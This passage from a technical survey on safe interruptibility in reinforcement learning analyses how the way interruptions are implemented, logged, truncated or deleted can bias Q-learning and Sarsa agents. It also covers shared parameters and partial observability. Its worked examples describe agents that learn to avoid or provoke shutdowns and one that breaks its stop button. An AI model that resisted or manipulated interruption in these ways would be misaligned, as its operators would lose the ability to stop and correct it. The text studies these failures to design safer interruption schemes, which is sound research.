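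Mentee's policy has the same form as an interruptible policy, in that the mentor picks the action with some probability and the agent picks it otherwise. But Mentee decides when to hand over control, and the probability falls to 0 instead of rising to 1. Cohen and colleagues don't show that Mentee is safely interruptible. The 2016 definition compares the agent with the best possible policy, while Mentee is only guaranteed to match its mentor, so it may fail to meet that definition even if nobody interrupts it. A weaker definition that uses the mentor's performance as the standard might suit it better. Even then, only its exploration would be safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still generalise badly and enter a trap while trying to earn reward.

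## Does it matter how an interruption is carried out and recorded?

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold for one kind of interruption. The operator's signal briefly changes the agent's policy, a fresh random draw at each step decides whether the change takes effect, and the agent records the action that reached the environment. Real systems often work differently, as when a supervisor picks up the robot, the software ends the episode, or an engineer deletes the interrupted runs afterwards.

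A Q-learning update depends on the state, action, reward, next state and whether the episode continues. The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) if it continues and r if it ends. Each way of interrupting the agent affects different parts of this update.

### What the update receives

In s2 of the two-state example (γ = 0.5), people make the agent take b, which earns 0, instead of a, which earns 1. Suppose the table already holds the correct values and the agent is about to take a in s2, or has just arrived there from s1.

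| How people interrupt the agent | Part of the update affected | Entry updated | Target | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force b, record b | None | b in s2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Force b, record a | Action | a in s2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Carry the robot to s1 before it earns anything | Reward (and often next state) | a in s2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Force b, record b, subtract 1 as a penalty | Reward | b in s2 | −1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 0 | 1.0 |
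| End the episode on arrival in s2 | Value of the next state | a in s1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The second row describes an easy programming mistake. A programmer might put the interruption mechanism between the agent and its environment, so that the agent sends a, the mechanism substitutes b, and the agent's log still shows a. In the third row, a human carries the agent away. This produces exactly the same data as the wrong log, so the agent learns the same thing. If interruptions take effect with a constant probability θ, always taking a is worth 2 − 2θ/3 in both cases. Sarsa learns this value, and Q-learning now also prefers to avoid s2 when θ is above 0.3.

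The penalty in the fourth row does no harm in this example. It lowers the entry for b, but Q-learning uses the highest entry in s2, which is still the one for a. The result is different if the operator forces the action the agent ought to take. If the operator nearly always forces a in s2, and the recorded reward includes a penalty each time, any penalty above 0.3 makes b the better choice in s1, and the agent stays away from s2. Recording a reward of 0 for the forced action, when the environment gave 1, has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The recorded reward for a forced action should therefore be whatever the environment gives for that action, even when that is 0.

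### Ending the episode

When an episode ends, the update counts all later rewards as zero. If the operator ends the episode on a fraction θ of the agent's arrivals in s2, the agent starts to prefer b in s1 once θ exceeds about 0.16. This threshold is roughly half the one for a misrecorded action, because the agent loses all later rewards instead of just one.

If expected future reward is negative, the same mistake makes interruptions attractive. A robot that receives a reward of −1 on every step forever has a value of −10 at γ = 0.9. If an interruption ends the episode after one more step, the target is −1, so the robot learns to get itself interrupted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out more generally that an agent gains by preventing or causing its own shutdown unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

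The off-switch task in that collection uses another method, which holds the agent in its cell until the episode ends. An interrupted episode therefore earns −100, while an uninterrupted one earns less than 50. An agent that doesn't press the button that disables the interruption averages less than −25, and one that does earns 50 minus the length of a slightly longer walk. Because the interruption is part of the environment, disabling it is the correct solution to the task that Q-learning is solving.

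Möhn tested interruptions in practice on the cart-pole task and recorded the experiments in a public notebook. In this task, the learner moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and normally receives a reward of 1 per step. In the interrupted version, the episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. He trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each correction over recently visited states and actions. Each learner went through at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes in each version of the task.

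| Learner | Mean position, uninterrupted | Mean position, interrupted | Standard deviation, uninterrupted | Standard deviation, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |

Both learners shifted to the left, away from the interruption, and Q-learning shifted further than Sarsa(λ). This is not evidence against the Q-learning theorem, because ending the episode breaks the theorem's assumptions. The shifts are also small, less than a fifth of the spread of positions, and Möhn gave no margin of error for them. He wrote that he ended up with "more questions than answers", and he wondered whether his baseline was fair.

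In his first version, an uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more time steps on the left, while an interrupted cart could not. He wrote in a comment under the name rmoehn that Armstrong had pointed out this could make even a perfectly interruptible learner look biased. The revised analysis ignores everything after the first crossing in both conditions. With that change, he found it "not obvious" that interruptions pushed the cart to the left, and he then collected ten times as much data for the figures above.

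Möhn listed the 2016 scheme, with its separate interruption policy and rising θ, as future work. He also listed training a second learner to interrupt the first in whatever way makes it behave worst. This would be a good fit for the formal definition, which must hold for every interruption scheme.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) provide clearer evidence in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, although they want robots to avoid interruptions. They assume that nobody has written down the true reward, so a supervisor's emergency stop gives useful information about what the robot did wrong. They fine-tune an existing policy with a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise.

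In one test on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Pronovost and colleagues set this added reward to 0 throughout but treated each stop as the end of the episode. With the reward always 0, the policy should not have changed, but it learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that a policy can't collect more reward once the episode is over, and this loss outweighs everything else in its objective.

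One proposed solution is to treat an interruption as the end of data collection but not the end of the task. The rollout still stops, but the target keeps the value of the next state. This is called truncation, as opposed to termination. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). In the two-state example with no added reward, the target for a in s1 goes back to 1 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0.

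Truncation does not remove the need for exploration. If people stop every run on arrival in s2, the agent never acts there, so the entries for s2 keep their initial values. If the table starts at zero, the target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0, so the agent still prefers b and avoids s2.

Pronovost and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they added unjustified, or false, stops. Their method, which used truncation, succeeded in 99% of attempts without false stops. When an episode of typical length had a 99% chance of a false stop, success fell to 61%. Missing 99% of the justified stops lowered it only to 95%. They attribute the difference to the states that the policy never sees after a false stop.

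In their experiments, a supervisor stopped the lander if it descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained with an earlier method learned only from the stops. Its only goal was to avoid them, so it kept away from the ground altogether, much as the warehouse robot avoids shutdowns by staying indoors.

### Deleting the interrupted episodes

Orseau and Armstrong warn against throwing away interrupted data, though this seems a natural fix if the data cause trouble. They support the warning with a small example, which runs roughly as follows.

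From the start state s0, action b leads to a state where the agent earns 1/2, so b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to s1, where every action has an equal chance of leading to s4, with a reward of 2/3, or to s3, with a reward of 0. The average reward from s1 is 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and the agent should choose b.

Now suppose people interrupt the agent whenever it reaches s3, and the engineer deletes every interrupted episode. Of 100 episodes that begin with a, about 50 go to s4 and stay in the data, and the other 50 are deleted. The remaining episodes all earned 2/3, so the agent values a at 2γ/3, which is more than γ/2. It switches to a, so it visits s3 and gets interrupted far more often.

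Letting some interruptions fail doesn't solve the problem. If the engineer deletes a share d of the episodes that reach s3, the estimate for a is γ · (2/3)/(2 − d), which is above γ/2 when d > 2/3. The definition of safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, so d also approaches 1 and the bias grows towards its maximum.

The deletion is harmful because it removes the move from s1 to s3, which happened before the interruption. If the engineer deletes only the step in which the operator forces an action in s3, half of the recorded moves from s1 still lead to s3, and the agent learns the correct γ/3. In general, deleting steps is harmless if, for a given state and action, the chance of keeping a step doesn't depend on the reward or the next state. The agent must still keep enough steps to learn about every action.

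Deleting single steps can therefore also go wrong if people interrupt an action partway through. Suppose boxes the warehouse robot carries in the rain are worth half as much, and its state doesn't record the weather. Without interruptions, it would earn 0.75 per trip on average. Going out would be worth 0.9 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.81) = 3.55, less than the 4.0 for sorting. If a human carries the robot inside whenever it rains and the engineer deletes those steps, only dry trips remain. The robot values going out at 4.74 and keeps going out when it should stay in and sort. If rain had no effect on the boxes, the same deletion would give the right value.

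In the off-switch task, *AI Safety Gridworlds* scores agents only on their uninterrupted episodes, and it notes in a footnote that this score could introduce a bias if used to train an agent. The paper also mentions a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. This fills in the missing data instead of discarding the episode, so it avoids the selection bias as long as the simulator gives the same rewards and next states as the real environment.

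Deleting interrupted steps is useful when several agents learn together and each one sees only its own actions. Suppose each of two robots earns 1 for lifting a crate with the other, 0 for lifting alone, and 0.4 for doing other work. The second robot would always lift, but an operator makes it stand still 90% of the time. The first robot therefore earns 0.1 on average from lifting and switches to other work. Its log is accurate but doesn't show that an operator was controlling its partner. If it deletes every step in which the operator interrupted its partner, lifting earns 1 in the remaining data.

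El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that pruning interrupted steps from the data works in general for independent learners, which don't see each other's actions, provided they can detect interruptions. They show that the transition probabilities in the pruned data are the same as they would be without interruptions. In their model, an interruption replaces an agent's action before the environment responds, so pruning doesn't bias the data towards good outcomes. Agents that see everyone's actions don't need pruning, because they can keep separate entries for "lift while the partner lifts" and "lift while the partner stands still".

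### Interruptions that last

Orseau and Armstrong compare their interruptions to "options", an older idea in reinforcement learning. An option is a temporary policy with one rule for when it can start and another for when it ends. Their interruptions have a starting rule but no ending rule. An operator can keep the signal on, but at each step there is a chance that the agent ignores it.

The alternative is to draw once, when the interruption begins, and keep the result until it ends. With θ = 0.928, a robot that has to stand still for ten steps then does so about 93% of the time, instead of 47% with separate draws. But when it fails to obey, it fails for all ten steps.

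Orseau and Armstrong prove nothing about this version, but Q-learning's target does not change, because the reward and next state still depend only on the state and the executed action. The Q-values therefore converge to the same limits if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates meet the usual conditions.

Drawing once for several steps can even help exploration. Suppose, as in the storeroom example, that an agent needs five free steps in a row to discover that its model is wrong. At step one million, with θ = 1 − 1/log t, each interruption fails with probability 0.072. Five separate failures have a probability of about 2 in a million. A single failure that lasts for five steps still has a probability of 0.072, which makes the free run about 36,000 times as likely.

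Conrad and colleagues, in their paper on drone navigation, add the missing rule for ending an interruption. Their termination function ζ gives the probability that a supervisor hands back control, given the history and the number of steps the interruption has lasted. If ζ is always 0.1, an interruption lasts ten steps on average, and about 35% last longer than that. If ζ is 0 until step 20 and then 1, every interruption lasts exactly 20 steps. ζ can also depend on the situation, as with one of their supervisors, which takes over when another aircraft comes within 2 metres and hands back control when all other aircraft are more than 3 metres away, or after 60 steps at the latest.

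They prove no theorem about learning with this rule. They assume that every interruption takes effect (θ = 1) and ask how well a trained drone flies after it gets control back. They simulated each flight with and without an interruption, using the same starting conditions and random seed, and counted how often the drone reached its destination only in the uninterrupted flight.

| Interruptions per flight | Total steps interrupted | Missions lost because of the interruption |
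|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | about 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | about 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |

The length of the longest single interruption predicted the damage better than the total interruption time. This damage occurred in drones that used a standard network with a memory of earlier observations. Conrad and colleagues also trained networks that receive a flag when someone has replaced their last action. In the main comparison, these networks had up to 74% fewer collisions after control returned and up to 69% fewer lost missions. All the experiments used a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and the test with a human involved a single operator.

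The training method skips interrupted steps when it credits the drone for its choices, but it still uses what happened during interruptions to estimate future reward. In principle, this could teach the drone to avoid being interrupted. In the training runs, though, each interruption starts at a random time and lasts a random length, regardless of where the drone is, so the drone can do little to avoid one except finish its flight sooner. That protection would disappear if supervisors interrupted the drone in response to danger during training.

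### Interruptions announced in advance

Conrad and colleagues call some of their interruptions "scheduled", but only the experimenters know the schedule. The drone gets no information about an interruption until someone has replaced its action. Orseau and Armstrong left open a harder problem, in which the agent is told about an interruption in advance and people want it to prepare.

Suppose a robot is carrying a fragile load and learns that it will have to stand still at the next step. Putting the load down first carries a penalty of 0.1. If the robot has to stop while holding the load, the load falls and the penalty is 1. The robot could also break its stop button, for a penalty of 0.05.

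| Choice | Cost if the robot ignores the coming stop | Cost if it counts the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1 |
| Put the load down | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Break the button | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A Q-learning robot with a correct log keeps walking and drops the load. It records the loss of 1 under standing still while holding the load, but its updates use the best action in that situation, which is to keep walking. A Sarsa robot takes the stop into account, but it then learns that breaking the button loses the least. Neither robot learns to choose the middle row, which is the choice people want.

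If the robot can't affect whether the stop happens, the last row disappears, and counting the stop leads to the right choice. A 2 am shutdown that works wherever the robot is, with a switch it can't reach, comes close to meeting this condition. The designers could then treat the stop as an ordinary part of the task. The difficulty remains if the robot can foresee and prevent the stop, because it has to count the stop when deciding what to do with the load and ignore it when deciding what to do about the button.

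## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks and partly observed environments?

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value it settles at.

Most practical agents face too many states to keep a separate estimate for each in a table. Instead, they use a neural network or a simpler formula whose parameters are shared across states. Some agents also observe only part of their surroundings, so different situations look identical to them. In both cases, one estimate has to fit data from several states, and interruptions change how much of that data comes from each state.

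### Two aisles that look the same

Suppose the warehouse robot works in two aisles, X and Y, which it visits equally often and can't tell apart. On each visit it uses either a fast grip (action a) or a slow grip (action c). The fast grip earns a reward of 1 in aisle X and 0 in aisle Y, where the boxes slip. The slow grip earns 0.4 in both. Each visit is a separate task with a single choice, so discounting plays no role. The robot has one table entry per grip.

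Without interruptions, each aisle supplies half the data for the fast grip, so the fast grip's entry settles at 0.5. The robot prefers the fast grip, which is the best it can do without knowing which aisle it is in.

Now an operator overrides the fast grip half the time in aisle X and makes the robot use the slow grip instead. If the robot chooses the fast grip on 100 visits to each aisle, it executes the fast grip 50 times in X and 100 times in Y. The fast grip's entry settles at 50/150 = 1/3, and Q-learning switches to the slow grip. This happens even though every record is accurate and the update correctly uses the executed action.

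The fast grip's value is (1 − θ)/(2 − θ) if the operator overrides it with probability θ in X, and 1/(2 − θ) if the operator does so in Y.

| θ | Value of the fast grip, overrides in X | Value of the fast grip, overrides in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 1 |

Safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, so with overrides in X the robot eventually prefers the slow grip and loses 0.1 per visit, however slowly θ rises.

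The right-hand column is probably the more common case, since operators tend to step in where an action goes wrong. Suppose the slow grip earns 0.6, which makes it the better choice. If θ is above 1/3 in aisle Y, the robot comes to prefer the fast grip, because the operator prevents most of its failures. It then tries the fast grip in Y more often, so the operator has to step in more often.

The Q-learning proof assumes that, once the state and the executed action are known, the reward doesn't depend on who chose the action. Here the learner observes only that it is in an aisle, not which one. If the operator blocks the fast grip in X, an executed fast grip is evidence that the robot is in Y. Safe Sarsa has the same problem, because it changes only the next action used in the target.

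Sharing an entry does no harm if the correct values are equal. This is why the robot could learn the value of carrying a box in the rain from its experience in dry weather.

### Estimates that depend on where the agent has been

The simplest kind of shared parameter is linear approximation. It describes each pair of state and action by a list of features φ(s, a) and estimates the Q-value as φ(s, a) · w, where w is a list of weights. Each update moves the weights in proportion to the features of the current pair. Updates balance out on average when

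Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a) · [r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, ·)] − Q(s, a)] = 0

Here d(s, a) is the share of the data that comes from the state-action pair (s, a). *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) proves that this condition is equivalent to the projected Bellman equation, Q = Π(HQ). H is the Bellman optimality operator from the Q-learning proof. Π replaces HQ with the closest function that the features can represent, weighting each pair's squared error by d. Interruptions change d, and therefore Π, but they don't change H.

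A table has one feature per state-action pair, so the sum splits into a separate equation for each entry and d cancels. In the two-aisle example, the fast grip has a single weight w for both aisles, so the equation is d(X, a) · (1 − w) + d(Y, a) · (0 − w) = 0. When d(Y, a) is twice d(X, a), w = 1/3.

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies learners that sort states into groups and store one value for each group and action. The projection then averages over each group, weighting states by how often the exploration policy visits them. Kara proves that if the exploration policy is fixed and the long-run visit frequencies settle, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of an artificial Markov decision process built from those frequencies. For an interrupted agent, the frequencies come from the interruptible policy. With a constant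 θ, the agent therefore converges, but to the solution of a task partly defined by the interruptions, such as a human carrying the robot in from the rain.

A network large enough to represent the correct values of all states would avoid this particular bias. With those values, the bracket in the equation would be zero for every pair, so they would solve it for any d, though other solutions might also exist.

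### Does Q-learning converge at all?

With shared weights, convergence is uncertain even without interruptions. Lee and Lim note that the projected Bellman equation can have no solution or several. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives an example with two states, two actions and features that can represent the correct Q-values exactly. The equation still has two solutions if the agent acts almost greedily. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs reached each one. Based on their numbers, the policy at the wrong solution has a discounted cost of about 6.6 from the first state, against 2.9 for the best policy. When the agent chose its actions completely at random, only the correct solution remained.

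Kara writes in the introduction that Q-learning can learn the optimal values exactly whenever the features can represent them, but this example contradicts that. A stronger condition, which Kara uses later, is sufficient. It requires that applying H to any function the features can represent gives another function they can represent. The projection then leaves the result unchanged, and the correct values are the only solution, with or without interruptions.

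Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, show that the number of solutions to this equation is sensitive to the agent's behaviour. In their example, which has one state and two actions, the agent uses the same ε-greedy policy to act and to compute its targets. Changing only ε changes whether the equation has no solution, one solution or several. Interruptions change the agent's behaviour much more than a small adjustment to ε does.

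The most encouraging recent results show that the weights at least stay bounded if the agent uses Boltzmann exploration, also called a softmax policy, mixed with a little uniformly random exploration. The policy adjusts for the size of the weights, so it doesn't become ever sharper as they grow. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves how quickly the weights approach a bounded set under such a policy, but not that they settle at a point. Mehta and Meyn prove convergence to a point only when there is a single weight, and say that two weights might circle forever.

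In Mehta and Meyn's version, the agent follows the softmax policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. An interruptible policy has the same form, with θ · I in place of ε and the interruption policy in place of the random choice. Their guarantee holds only when ε is small enough, but θ has to approach 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that people interrupt most of the time.

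A second made-up example shows that this gap can matter. From state 1, a robot always moves to state 2 and earns 0. In state 2 it can stay and earn −0.1, or go back to state 1 and earn 0. The estimate for going back has its own entry, but the other two estimates share a weight w. The estimate is w for leaving state 1 and 2w for staying in state 2. If γ = 0.9, w starts at 1 and the entry for going back starts at 0, the robot wrongly prefers to stay.

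Leaving state 1 has a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so each departure raises w by 0.8w times the learning rate. Each stay in state 2 has a target of 1.8w − 0.1 and lowers w by (0.4w + 0.2) times the learning rate.

| | Stays per round trip | Average push on w per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions, ε = 0.1 | 19 | −6.8w − 3.8 |
| Operator forces the robot back, θ = 0.9 | 0.105 | +0.76w − 0.02 |

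Without interruptions, w falls until the robot's value estimates favor going back, which is correct. When the operator interrupts and makes the robot take the better action nine times out of ten, w grows without limit, and the estimates favor staying by an ever larger margin. The same interruptions would do no harm if the robot stored its estimates in a table.

An older condition for convergence excludes such cases but is very strict. As Kara explains it, *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) requires the exploration policy to stay close to the greedy one. If each action in a state has its own feature, the agent's probability of taking any action that could become greedy must exceed γ². With γ = 0.9, that is 81%, so two actions can't both meet the requirement. Even Q-learning with a table fails this condition, although it converges.

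Lim and Lee prove convergence under a different condition, which includes the tabular case. The condition always holds if the update includes a large enough term pulling the weights towards zero. In the example, this term would stop w from growing without bound, but the value w converges to would still depend on d, and the term also changes the learned values.

### Giving the learner a memory

Agents that can't see everything often act on a summary of their past, such as the last few observations or the internal memory of a neural network. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) calls this summary an agent state and notes that the standard Q-learning proof doesn't apply directly, because what happens next can depend on more than the summary contains. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) adds that both the learned values and the resulting greedy policy depend on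 how the agent behaved during learning. Interruptions are part of that behavior, so the values and policy can depend on them too.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence under a "state-uniformity" condition, which roughly means that all histories with the same summary have the same optimal Q-values. Under this condition, the agent's behaviour no longer directly affects the result. The two aisles fail the condition, since the fast grip is worth 1 in one aisle and 0 in the other.

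A better memory can restore the guarantee. If the robot always turns left into aisle X and right into aisle Y, remembering its last turn lets it keep a separate entry for each aisle. It learns to use the fast grip in X and the slow one in Y, which earns 0.7 per visit on average. Overrides can't change either value as long as enough of them fail.

Letting the robot see the operator's signal works less reliably. If the operator signals on every visit to X, the signal identifies the aisle. But if the operator signals on only half of those visits and the robot always obeys, the visits without a signal include one to X for every two to Y. The fast grip is worth 1/3 on those visits, so the robot has the same problem as before.

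Kara bounds the error of a learner that remembers only the last N observations and actions. One part of the error depends on how quickly older information stops being useful for guessing the hidden state. A longer memory reduces that part but requires more data. With two possible observations and two actions, a memory of five steps distinguishes 2,048 histories, and the learner has to try both actions in each.

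### Correcting the data

In the two aisles, the biased entry lacks the fast grips that the operator prevented. It contains no forced steps, so deleting forced steps doesn't help. One can correct for the missing grips by weighting each step by the base policy's probability of the executed action, divided by the interruptible policy's probability of that action. With θ = 0.5, each fast grip in X counts twice, and the entry returns to (50 × 2)/(50 × 2 + 100) = 0.5. With θ = 0.99, each one counts 100 times, so the estimate becomes noisy, as reweighted policy gradients do. The log must also contain the probability of an override at each step, which depends on which aisle the robot is in, and the robot can't tell.

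These weights correct only the choice of action, but in most tasks interruptions also change which states the agent visits next. To control the whole distribution, Lim and Lee mention the replay buffer, where many agents store their past steps. Learning from samples of the buffer can stand in for drawing data from a fixed distribution. If designers sample every pair of state and action in fixed shares, the distribution d is the same with and without interruptions, and so are the solutions of the projected equation. This works when a network shares parameters between states that can be distinguished in the log. In the two aisles, it works only if the log records which aisle the agent is in.

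El Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into. As future work, they suggested replaying observations more often from agents that have gone a long time without interruption. That should reduce the excess of data from the states interruptions lead to, but it wouldn't correct the fast grip's value, because the time since the last interruption doesn't indicate which aisle the robot is in now.

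Langlois and Everitt also prove their convergence theorems for tabular learners. The cart-pole and drone experiments were designed for other purposes and don't isolate the effect of shared parameters. A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice under identical interruptions, once on the raw data and once with fixed replay shares. Training a tabular learner on the same raw data would show whether something other than shared parameters caused the difference.
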